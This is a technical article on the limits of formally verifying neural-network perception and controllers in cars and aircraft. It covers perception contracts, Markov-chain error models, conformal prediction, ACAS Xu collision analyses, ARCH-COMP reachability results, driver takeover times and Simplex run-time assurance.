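Settling 94% of the problems doesn't show that the tools are close to handling a car's vision, because the entrants voted on which benchmarks to include, and the image problems are far smaller than those a car would pose. The competition's object detector, a cut-down version of YOLOv2, takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The 1,000-by-600 image mentioned earlier has more than 200 times as many pixels. Tools had to show that at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the object when the pixels change slightly.

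Another benchmark moves the camera instead of altering pixels freely, which is closer to what happens on a vehicle. The shifts are about 10^-5 metres, or a hundredth of a millimetre. The car in the dusk example travels about 1.5 metres between two readings, which is 150,000 times as far.

The number of input variables, as well as the size of the network, limits what can be proved. One benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it contains only 18 problems, and in some of them only a single pixel may change. Verifiers can cover much larger sets of inputs when a network has few input variables, as with the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which take five numbers instead of an image.

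Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy counts only those for which a verifier also proves that no small change can alter the label. Ladner and colleagues report both for several networks that a contributor had trained specifically to be verifiable. One of them, which sorts the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, has a standard accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range.

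The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 6.58% of the images. That leaves about 11% that the network labels correctly but can mislabel after a change too small to notice. A wider version of the network had a higher standard accuracy (85.37%) but a lower certified accuracy (60.28%), and the verifier ran out of time more than twice as often. A version trained to withstand changes four times as large had a standard accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

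Even a certified accuracy of 100% would not prove that a network labels images correctly in general, because it covers only the test images and slightly altered versions of them. A verifier might prove that a photograph of a person in a dark coat keeps the label "pedestrian" under slight changes, but that proof would not cover the next person in a dark coat, whose image differs in almost every pixel. A network can also easily be stable without being correct, since one that labels every image "empty road" never changes its answer.

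Limits on how much each pixel can change also describe changes in real images poorly. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that a slightly different camera angle can change every pixel at once. Limits wide enough to include the new view would define a set of images that is mostly visual noise no camera produces, and no useful network could give the same answer for all of them.

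### A model in place of the camera

To prove that a car stops in time, a verifier has to follow the whole closed loop, but the loop still lacks a formula for the camera image. Engineers can write that formula themselves for very simple scenes. Estornell and colleagues did so for standard control exercises such as Acrobot, a pair of jointed arms. They cut the picture into its moving parts, describe how each part turns or shifts as the state changes, and put the parts back together. If an arm's angle is between 40 and 45 degrees, the method gives a range for each pixel that is certain to contain its true value. A street has too many kinds of parts for this method, and they don't move by simple rules.

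A neural network can learn to imitate a camera when nobody can write a formula for the images it produces. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, trained a network to generate the camera's 96-by-96-pixel image from a physical state. They penalised it for wrong pixels, especially those that influence the controller, and for images that led the controller to a different action than the camera's image would. With this network in place of the camera, the verifier can track a set of starting states through the whole control loop for 20 steps.

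Any looseness in the bounds builds up with each step, so Geng and colleagues divide the starting states into cells. The verifier certifies a cell if it can prove that all the states in it keep the property, or that all of them break it. Every other cell stays undecided, because it contains both good and bad starting states or because the bounds are too loose. In the first case, it makes sense to cut the cell along the boundary between the good and bad states. In the second, it makes sense to cut wherever that would most narrow the range of the controller's actions. The researchers use quick simulations to choose each cut. A bad choice wastes time but can't produce a false certificate, because every certificate comes from the sound bounds.

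They tested this on CartPole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The state has four variables, so halving a cell in every direction produces 16 smaller ones. After 800 seconds, halving in every direction left 21.88% of the starting states undecided, while the new rule left 8.18%. Much of the gain came from cutting along the cart's speed. The speed isn't visible in a single image and hardly affects whether the pole falls, but it changes where the cart appears in later images. Plain intervals certified nothing on this task in more than 130,000 attempts, for the same reason that they failed on ReLU(x) − x.

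Results were worse on the task most like driving, in which a simulated car starts 6 to 8 metres behind a stopped vehicle at about 22 km/h and has to stop within 3.5 metres of it without a collision. Even with the best rule, 55.55% of the starting states remained undecided after 800 seconds. Most of the looseness came from the images rather than the physics, and their share grew with cell size.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the certificates hold only for the loop that contains the imitation. To check its accuracy, they compared runs that used the imitation with runs that used the simulator's own images. The states differed on average by less than 1% of their range in three exercises and by 4.45% in the braking task. These averages are encouraging, but a certificate for the real system would need a limit on the worst difference, which they leave to future work.

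A certificate also covers only one fixed set of conditions if the imitation of the camera produces exactly one image per state. Earlier imitations took random numbers along with the state, so one state could produce many images. Geng and colleagues removed the random input because it had no physical meaning and forced the verifier to consider images that the camera never produces. In their tests, an imitation with random input gave results 1.9 to 69 times less precise. But real cameras do produce many images of the same state, since light and weather vary. A certificate could cover both noon and dusk only if engineers added the light level to the state and the imitation learned its effects.

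### Perception contracts

Engineers can avoid modelling images if they put limits on the readings instead. A perception contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable readings. As Miao and colleagues define it, the contract refers to an invariant R that contains only safe states, and to a range of environments E′. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment e in E′, the reading h(x, e) is in M(x).
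- Correctness: for every state x in R and every reading y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is in R.

If both hold, a car that starts in R stays there as long as the environment stays within E′.

A little arithmetic turns the dusk example into a contract. At 15 metres per second, the car needs a gap of 21.75 metres when it begins to brake. It travels 1.5 metres between readings, so it can wait for the next reading before braking only if the current gap is at least 23.25 metres. Suppose the controller brakes whenever the reading is 25 metres or less. For true gaps of 23.25 metres or more, the contract can allow any reading, because braking early does no harm to the pedestrian. For smaller gaps, it can allow only readings of 25 metres or less. These limits are enough to prove correctness at this speed, and a full contract would repeat the calculation for every other speed.

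The perception module with the dusk error violates this contract. It overestimates distances by a fifth, so it reports a true gap of 23 metres as 27.6. The engineers could restore safety by making the controller brake at 27.9 metres, but in good light the car would then stop up to 9 metres short of the pedestrian, although 3 metres would be enough. A module that fails to detect the pedestrian violates any contract of this kind, whatever the braking threshold.

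Mathematics can settle correctness, which depends only on the physics and the controller. Conformance is harder to prove because it depends on every image that could arise in E′, and the formula needed to describe them is missing. Researchers have used contracts to analyse lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight, but they check conformance on data. If the data are simulated, or include no one in a dark coat, the contract may fail on the street even if the proof is correct.

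The controller can't use a contract in this form during a drive, because it doesn't have access to the car's true state and so can't look up M(x). Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract by working out, for each reading, the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of these states that still belongs to R. They prove that this correction keeps the car safe if conformance holds and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. For the car at dusk, a reading of 25 metres might mean a true gap of 20 to 26 metres, and the controller would brake for the smallest gap in that range from which it could still stop in time.

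They tested the method on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. A Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of one, was trained on 5,000 pairs of states and readings to predict the possible true states. The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with camera-based perception it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. It left its lane or crashed in the other 45.

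The correction kept the car safe in 33 of those 45 scenarios, and journeys took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. In each of the 12 failures, Miao and colleagues found moments when the true state lay outside the predicted set, so the theorem did not apply. One controller was safe in all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios and another in only 6, although both used the same perception software. Perhaps the less successful controller steered the car into situations where the predictions were worse. If so, conformance measured with one controller may not hold for another.

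On data from new scenarios, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The theorem requires this to happen at every step, and at ten readings a second, an 8.8% failure rate means nearly one failure a second. Most of these failures evidently do no harm, since the car completed 33 of the difficult scenarios. The experiment therefore supports the correction as a useful safety measure much more than it supports the guarantee.

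### Counting the errors

If engineers can't rule out errors, they can count them and calculate how often they would lead to failure. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. The researchers sorted the distances into five classes and the angles into three, and compared the network's answers with the truth on 11,108 images. The resulting table of counts is called a confusion matrix. As percentages, the part for the heading looks like this:

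| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network in the closed loop. Together with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement, they form a Markov chain, a model that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. The chain doesn't grow with the size of the network or the complexity of the images, because it contains neither the network nor the images.

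Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight. TaxiNet reads its position correctly 84.2% of the time and places it to the right 14.8% of the time. It reads the heading correctly 67.5% of the time and as pointing left 30.4% of the time. The controller goes straight if both readings are correct, which has a probability of 0.842 × 0.675 = 0.568. It also goes straight if the errors cancel out, mainly when the aircraft is read as right of the line but pointing left (0.148 × 0.304 = 0.045). So it makes the correct move about 61% of the time. It turns right 26.6% of the time and left 12.1% of the time.

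After a mistaken right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing away from it. The controller should turn left, but 19.9% of the time it goes straight and takes the aircraft to the taxiway's edge. There it has a 17.2% probability of going straight again, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway. This sequence has a probability of 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.9%. A probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, which takes less than a tenth of a second for a run of 29 moves.

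Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard that tries to recognise unreliable readings as they occur. They based it on patterns of activity inside the network that had accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees on other images. The guard rejected 17.9% of the 11,108 images, and the network was more accurate on the rest. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it stops the operation.

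The published chains imply the failure probabilities below for an aircraft that starts on the line, pointing along it. A run ends in failure if the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

| Failure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 29 moves | about 21% | about 14% |
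| Turns too far within 3 moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Turns too far within 29 moves | about 26% | about 13% |

Nearly half of all runs without the guard fail within 29 moves, compared with about 27% of those with it. A guard that rejects fewer than one image in five can thus prevent over 40% of the failures in this model. This comparison between the columns is more informative than the failure rates themselves, which are not forecasts for a Boeing aircraft. A single turn in the model moves the aircraft into a different class of position, while a real controller can correct its course by a fraction of a degree.

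The calculation assumes that the 11,108 images are a representative, independent sample of what the camera will capture, and that the source of images doesn't change. Distribution shift would therefore invalidate the figures, and nothing in the model would reveal it. The researchers also calculated confidence intervals, which account for the limited number of images but not for unrepresentative ones. That calculation took so long that they could complete it for only three moves.

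The chain also draws a new, independent error at every move, so it may understate runs of mistakes that share a lasting cause, such as glare. The model likewise gives each new picture an 82.1% chance of acceptance by the guard, whatever happened to the last one. But a second picture from the same spot in the same light will look much like the first, so the system might stop far more often than the model predicts.

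### Sets that probably contain the truth

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can support both perception contracts and error counts. It turns a network's single answer into a set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Engineers take labelled images that the network did not train on and score the network's error on each, for example as one minus the probability it assigned to the true state. They then pick a cut-off from the sorted scores. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score would be no higher than the cut-off. With 825 labelled images and a target of 95%, the cut-off is the 785th lowest score, because 0.95 × (825 + 1) is 784.7, which is rounded up.

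The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the network is, since a poor network gets larger sets, but the new image must come from the same source as the calibration images. For a perception contract, such a set can replace the learned set of possible true states. The engineers choose in advance how often it should contain the true state, whereas Miao and colleagues could only measure the 91.2% afterwards. For a Markov chain, the confusion matrix counts how often the network outputs each set instead of each single answer.

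Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, combined the method with a shield, which filters the controller's actions. They first assumed perfect perception and calculated, for each state and action, the lowest achievable probability of failure within five moves. The shield allows an action only if this probability is below a limit. With imperfect perception, the action must pass this test in every state of the conformal set. If the set contains "left of the line" and "on the line", for example, a left turn must pass in both.

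Sometimes no action passes, and the system is stuck. It then has to stop, take another picture or call a human. In a simulated version of the taxiing task, with a small robot as the aircraft, Scarbro and colleagues set the conformal sets to contain the truth 95%, 99% or 99.5% of the time. Higher settings led to fewer failures but produced larger sets, so the robot got stuck more often. Compared with a shield that treated each reading as correct, the robot completed more runs at 95% but fewer at the higher settings.

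The percentage applies to a single image, and a run involves many. If each set has a 95% probability of containing the truth and the errors are independent, there is only a 21% chance that every set in a 30-move run contains it. The shield has a similar problem even with perfect perception. Scarbro and colleagues prove that, if the robot never gets stuck, its probability of failure over n moves is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n, where λ is the limit on each action. At the strictest limit they tested, 10%, the bound over 30 moves is 96%, though the true probability may be much lower.

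Scarbro and colleagues have no equivalent theorem for imperfect perception, partly because the shield changes which images the robot sees. They took the calibration images at random places on the taxiway, but a shielded robot spends its time where its permitted actions lead. The two sets of images may differ even if the light, the camera and the taxiway stay the same, and the 95% figure may no longer hold. The researchers propose to collect new images with the shielded robot, recalibrate, and repeat the process, but they have not yet tested whether this would secure the guarantee.

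## Why is a fast controller hard to verify even when its sensors are perfect?

Suppose the car's perception module always gave the controller the true gap and the true speed. Engineers would no longer need a formula for camera images. They would only have to model the control program and the laws of motion, and they can write down both. Proving the system safe would still be hard, because a correct command can still come too late, and every command changes the situation the controller faces a moment later.

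### Delay and deadlines

A car that travels at speed v, reacts after a delay d and then brakes at a rate a needs this distance to stop:

v·d + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² covers 33.3 metres between the start of braking and stopping. A half-second delay before braking adds 10 metres, for a total of 43.3, and a one-second delay brings the total to 53.3. If two controllers make the same decision to brake for a pedestrian standing 50 metres ahead, the car with the half-second delay stops in time, but the car with the one-second delay is still moving at 6.3 m/s when it reaches the pedestrian.

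Part of the delay comes from the sensors and the brakes, and the rest is computing time. Engineers usually give the control program a deadline, such as 100 milliseconds, and then have to show that it always finishes by then. To do this, they need to know the worst-case execution time, which is the longest the program can take on a given processor for any input. An average isn't enough, because a program that usually takes 20 milliseconds but needs 300 once an hour will still miss some deadlines.

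The simplest way to estimate a program's longest running time is to run it many times, note the longest run and add a margin, but the tests may miss a much slower case. The alternative is to calculate an upper bound from the program's instructions and a model of the processor. This bound won't be too low if the model is right, but it can be far too high. Fetching a number from main memory can take a hundred times as long as fetching it from the cache, a small fast memory inside the processor. If the analysis doesn't establish which memory holds the number, the bound has to include the slower time.

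Most neural networks do the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so the difficulty lies in fetching the numbers from memory. According to Ladner and colleagues, each network in the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has about 13,000 parameters. At four bytes each, they take up about 52 kilobytes, which fits in a cache. A vision network with 12.5 million parameters would take up 50 megabytes, and the processor would have to fetch most of them from main memory on every run.

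If the memory delivers 25 gigabytes a second, fetching the parameters takes 2 milliseconds. If four processor cores share the memory equally and all need it at once, fetching them takes 8 milliseconds, or longer if the network's core gets less than an equal share. The network's running time therefore depends on what the other programs are doing, so engineers can't bound it without also bounding those programs' memory use. They can reserve a fixed share of the memory's bandwidth for each program, but this wastes capacity. Graphics processors, which run most large networks, are even harder to analyse because manufacturers publish little about how these processors schedule work.

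The running time of the software around the network also varies. A tracker that compares every new detection with every object on record makes 100 comparisons when there are ten of each, and 10,000 when there are a hundred of each. It is therefore slowest in a crowd, where a late command is most likely to hurt someone.

### Infinitely many starts

A real car's speed, braking rate and delay all vary. Suppose the speed lies between 19 and 21 m/s, the braking rate between 5 and 7 m/s², and the delay between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds. The stopping distance then ranges from 31.5 metres, with the lowest speed, strongest braking and shortest delay, to 58.8 metres, with the highest speed, weakest braking and longest delay.

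Random tests would probably miss that worst case. If the three values are chosen uniformly at random from their ranges, only about one test in 8,500 produces a stop within a metre of the longest, because all three values have to be close to their worst at once. In a thousand tests, there is an 89% chance that no stop is longer than 57.8 metres. Near-worst cases become much rarer with more variables. With ten, all of them fall in the worst tenth of their ranges in only one test in ten billion.

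In this example, the worst case can be calculated without any testing. The stopping distance always rises with speed and delay and falls with stronger braking, so it is longest at the highest speed, the longest delay and the weakest braking. This shortcut is not available when the controller uses feedback. A controller that adjusts the brakes ten times a second may respond to a slightly higher speed by braking earlier or harder, and the faster car may then stop in a shorter distance than the slower one, so the worst case can be anywhere in the ranges of speed, delay and braking strength.

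Feedback can also cause problems that none of the parts would cause alone. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a driverless vehicle with three sensible functions. A planner chose the path, a safety function braked hard when the vehicle strayed from the path and came too near an obstacle, and the steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the mechanism. When the vehicle had to make a tight turn from a near standstill, the steering limit kept it from following the path, and it headed for a concrete barrier. The safety function then braked, which lowered the speed and tightened the steering limit further, so the vehicle could get stuck, stuttering in the middle of the junction. An analysis traced the behaviour to an unfortunate choice of parameters and found no inherent flaw in the software design.

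### How small errors grow

Reachability tools are meant to cover all such cases at once by calculating the set of reachable states one time step after another. The exact set's shape soon becomes complicated, so after each step the tool encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box. This over-approximation is sound, but the box also contains states the system can't reach, and the next step's calculation includes them.

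The set of extra states can grow quickly. A car that keeps correcting its position in a lane swings slightly from side to side. If its distance from the lane's centre is plotted against its heading, with suitable scales, its state moves round a circle. Suppose the possible states form a square on this plot, and the motion turns the square by 45 degrees in each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides 1.41 times as long as the square's. The tool takes this box as the new set and repeats the process, so after 20 steps the sides are 1,024 times their original length. The tool then can't rule out that the car leaves the road, although the true set has not grown.

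Shorter steps make this wrapping error worse. Over one full turn, eight steps of 45 degrees make the sides 16 times as long, while 80 steps of 4.5 degrees make them more than 300 times as long. In this respect, a controller that acts more often is harder to verify, even if it controls the car better.

Shapes that fit the set more closely reduce the problem. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared their own tool CLIPPER, which uses upright boxes, with CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich whose shapes can turn with the set. On a simple model of a steered car, CLIPPER took 79.1 seconds to complete a proof and CORA took 13.3. Akinwande and colleagues think CLIPPER was probably slower because of wrapping error. CORA did worse on some of the larger systems, including a model aeroplane with 12 state variables that CLIPPER could handle, perhaps because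 its more flexible shapes need more computation as the number of variables rises.

A box also discards the relationships between variables and between time steps. When boxes are too loose, CLIPPER combines all the time steps into one formula and propagates bounds through it, so later bounds are still expressed in terms of the starting state. It can also split the set of states at an intermediate time instead of only at the start. With the same number of pieces, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on the two systems tested.

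A car that switches from cruising to emergency braking is a hybrid system, meaning it moves continuously but its equations change at certain moments. Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya proved in 1995 that no algorithm can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it ever reaches a given state. This is true even of systems with very simple equations, because they can simulate a computer. The system can store a whole number n as a quantity of size 1/2^n, so that halving the quantity adds one to the number and doubling it subtracts one. With two such counters, and the switches between equations acting as the program, the system can run any computer program. An algorithm that decided reachability for all hybrid systems could therefore decide whether any program ever stops, which Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

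The theorem has little bearing on any particular car, since no physical quantity stores numbers with unlimited precision. But it means a general-purpose tool must sometimes return "unknown" or run forever. In practice, most tools also analyze only a fixed number of seconds of the system's behavior.

### Forty-five networks that steer aircraft

Researchers have studied ACAS Xu more than almost any other neural controller. It tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation, stored it in a very large table, and later trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space. The networks researchers analyse come from an early prototype.

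There are 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft are at the same height (nine values) determine which network runs. The output is one of five pieces of advice: a strong or weak turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

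In 2017 Katz and colleagues published ten properties that these networks should have, together with Reluplex, an early network verifier. One property requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which gives 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 network verification competition, tools had 116 seconds for each check. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. Hardware has also improved since 2017, but checking single decisions is close to solved for networks of this size.

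The ten properties do not include a guarantee that the aircraft won't collide. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that no collision would occur under very generous assumptions. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice exactly and at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. The paper counts it as a collision if the two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other horizontally while at the same height.

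Bak and Tran avoided analysing the inside of the networks. They rounded each state to a point on a grid before a network read it, so that a network had only finitely many possible inputs and they could simply run it on each one. Then they worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups, by position, speeds, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft were approaching each other vertically.
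2. For each group, they calculated exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier under the advice in question.
3. They ran the networks on those states and kept only the ones in which a network really would have given that advice.
4. They repeated this, second by second, until no states were left or the aircraft were more than 18.5 kilometres apart, beyond the system's range.

If every group runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe. If a path leads all the way back out of range, it may describe a real collision, so the researchers replayed it with the original networks, without rounding, to check. They also proved that refining the grid must eventually produce either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original one.

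It produced collisions, usually within a minute. In one, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is flying slowly and the two still collide. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, or adding the advice "do not turn". In another, a faster intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turns the aircraft back into it.

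A third collision ended a 159-second encounter. A few seconds before the end, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles mean straight behind, but the network received them as numbers at opposite ends of its range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

The proofs don't rule out the collisions because each proof concerns a single decision. One property requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. A controller that turned left one second and right the next would always satisfy it, but would fly more or less straight into the intruder. Whether a turn is enough depends on how fast the aircraft is, how long it keeps turning and what the network advises afterwards, and the property specifies none of these. Properties of single decisions also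 don't compare the advice on either side of a jump in the inputs. Collisions would therefore have been possible even if all 186 checks had succeeded.

These collisions are rare in random tests. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same assumptions. Batches averaged 17.07 collisions (about one in 88,000 encounters) when both aircraft were at the same height, and 0.07 (about one in 21 million) when they approached each other vertically. The simulations could also have misled an operator into thinking that fast aircraft were safe. In the same-height collisions they found, the aircraft never flew faster than 138 m/s, but the backward search found a collision at 269 m/s.

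The rarer a failure is, the less it adds to the overall risk. Developers have often judged collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of collisions in simulations with and without them. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the case where the aircraft turns back into the intruder's path.

Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe for part of the range, with aircraft flying at 305 to 366 m/s. The proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. Just below those speeds, at 294 m/s, they found a case where the original networks lead to a collision. The proof does not cover the original networks even at high speed, because rounding can change their advice. A manufacturer could build the rounding into the product, which would then behave like a large table of answers. The networks were introduced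 to replace such a table, but even with rounding, they would take up far less memory than the table.

### What current tools can prove

ACAS Xu suits this method because its networks have few inputs and choose among only five pieces of advice. For controllers that give continuously varying commands, the best overview comes from ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition of verification tools. In the 2026 edition, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools did on 12 control problems. All the controllers have fewer than a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers, and in every case the controller receives the exact state. Six of the problems show the range:

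| System | State variables | Time between commands | Period covered | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 6 | 0.1 s | 5 s | All four tools proved it safe |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 0.05 s | 1 s | Three tools proved the requirement, one found a violation |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 0.1 s | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 0.1 s | 5 s | Two tools proved it, one could not decide |
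| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 1 s | 40 s | No tool could decide |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.02 s | 10 s | One tool proved it for a smaller set of starts |

The first problem is the most similar to the braking car. Both vehicles are travelling at just over 30 m/s, 79 to 100 metres apart, when the one in front begins to slow down. The car behind has to stay back by at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. Even the slowest tool needed only about three seconds to prove this, but the proof covers just five seconds of one manoeuvre and lets the car's starting speed vary by only 0.2 m/s. At ten commands a second, a half-hour drive involves 18,000 decisions, compared with 50 here. To prove safety for an unlimited time, engineers need an invariant.

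Many proofs depend on the set of starting states being small. The verification tool JuliaReach could not prove that the drone climbs to the right height and stays there. It succeeded when the researchers made the range of each of the six uncertain variables a hundred times narrower, which left a trillionth of the original set. CROWN-Reach proved the same property for the full set after dividing it into 1,024 pieces, which took almost an hour. CORA proved it for the full set in 33 seconds. For the pole on a cart, CORA's proof covers 40% of the range of each of four variables, or about 2.6% of the starting states.

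Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the pole is so difficult because the time between commands is short, and the bounds can loosen with every command. They attribute the failures on spacecraft docking to its speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other craft, though the motion itself is simple. The spacecraft behaves well in simulations, but CORA's calculated set "explodes" over time, so the tool can't distinguish a faulty controller from loose bounds.

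Three tools modelled the pendulum's controller as reading the state every 0.05 seconds and holding its command in between, and they proved that the pendulum is within the required angles from half a second onwards. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse controllers that react continuously. Under that assumption, the pendulum reaches those angles too late from some starting states, so the requirement fails. The network and the physics are the same in both cases, so a controller that reacts faster is not automatically safer. The proof with the 0.05-second interval also assumes that every command arrives on schedule, so it would not apply to a system whose processor sometimes runs late.

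Whether a tool can verify a controller can even depend on how the motion is described mathematically. In ARCH-COMP, CORA analysed the drone's continuous motion and proved the drone safe. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with steps of a tenth of a second, neither CORA nor their own tool could determine whether the drone was safe. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note more generally that a formal guarantee holds for the model and not for the actual system, so it may fail if tyres, wind or brake wear differ from what the model assumes.

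Tools at ARCH-COMP have recently improved more in speed than in the range of problems they can verify. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 problems, and Sasaki and colleagues found the returning tools' verdicts essentially unchanged a year later. JuliaReach's time on one double-pendulum problem fell from 40 minutes to 14.

Training the controller differently may speed up verification more than using a faster tool. In one ARCH-COMP problem, a robot drives around an obstacle, controlled by either of two networks of the same size. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the network trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. The problem is small, so we don't yet know how well this works for larger controllers, which ARCH-COMP does not yet include.

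### Why a person can't take over in time

Experiments on drivers suggest that a human supervisor would step in far too slowly to make up for a reactive controller that nobody can prove safe. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulated self-driving car to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. The participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels between 38 and 514 metres.

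People respond faster in an emergency. In the earlier experiments that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, many of which involved urgent situations, drivers took about three seconds on average. The car still travels 60 metres before the brakes come on and stops after 93 metres in total, compared with 43 for the controller with a half-second delay. Some drivers also take longer than the average, and a safety argument has to include them.

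All these times are measured from a request to take over. A controller that is making a mistake often gives no sign of it, so the supervisor has to notice the mistake first, which could be hard. In the ACAS Xu collisions, a pilot overruling the turn into the intruder's path would have to predict the positions of both aircraft better than a system designed for that calculation. A supervisor is more useful for decisions that leave minutes to think, such as whether a car should set off in fog.

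Engineers could include the supervisor in the reachability calculation as one more uncertain delay. Given the range of delays Eriksson and Stanton measured, a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² would stop between 71 and 547 metres after the request.

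## Can a simple verified backup make an unverified controller safe?

In run-time assurance, a controller that nobody can verify drives the vehicle, and a monitor switches to a simple, trusted backup before the unverified controller can cause harm. The switch can happen within a fraction of a second, faster than a person could take over. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, so the unverified controller can be a neural network of any size. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents the method as a practical complement to testing and proof where complete verification is still infeasible.

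### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have proved that Bubble Sort, a simple but slow program, sorts lists correctly. They also have a much faster program that is too complex to verify. They can run the fast program first, allowing it to rearrange the items but not to add, delete or change any, and then check in one pass through the list that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The combination always sorts correctly, even if a person replaces the fast program.

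A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. The monitor can check only whether the backup could still rescue the vehicle after the command takes effect. If so, the command goes through, and otherwise the backup takes over. This is the Simplex architecture, and Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states where the older laws can stabilize it.

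The monitor can't wait for a rule to be broken. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore needs a set S of states from which the backup is certain to succeed. If the vehicle starts in S, it never leaves S, whatever the untrusted controller commands, as long as four premises hold:

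- The monitor has an accurate estimate of the vehicle's state.
- The physical model correctly predicts the next state.
- S contains no unsafe states and is an invariant while the backup is in control.
- The monitor checks every command before it takes effect, and any switch to the backup happens on time.

The proof has two cases. If a command passes the check, the next state is in S because the monitor has just checked that it is. If the command fails, the backup acts, and the next state is in S because S is an invariant. The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so engineers can replace it without repeating the proof.

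Designers must still keep the unverified controller from interfering with the rest of the system. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the backup, and that the backup always runs on time. A large neural network could break the second condition by taking up most of the bandwidth of a shared memory, even if it never issued a bad command.

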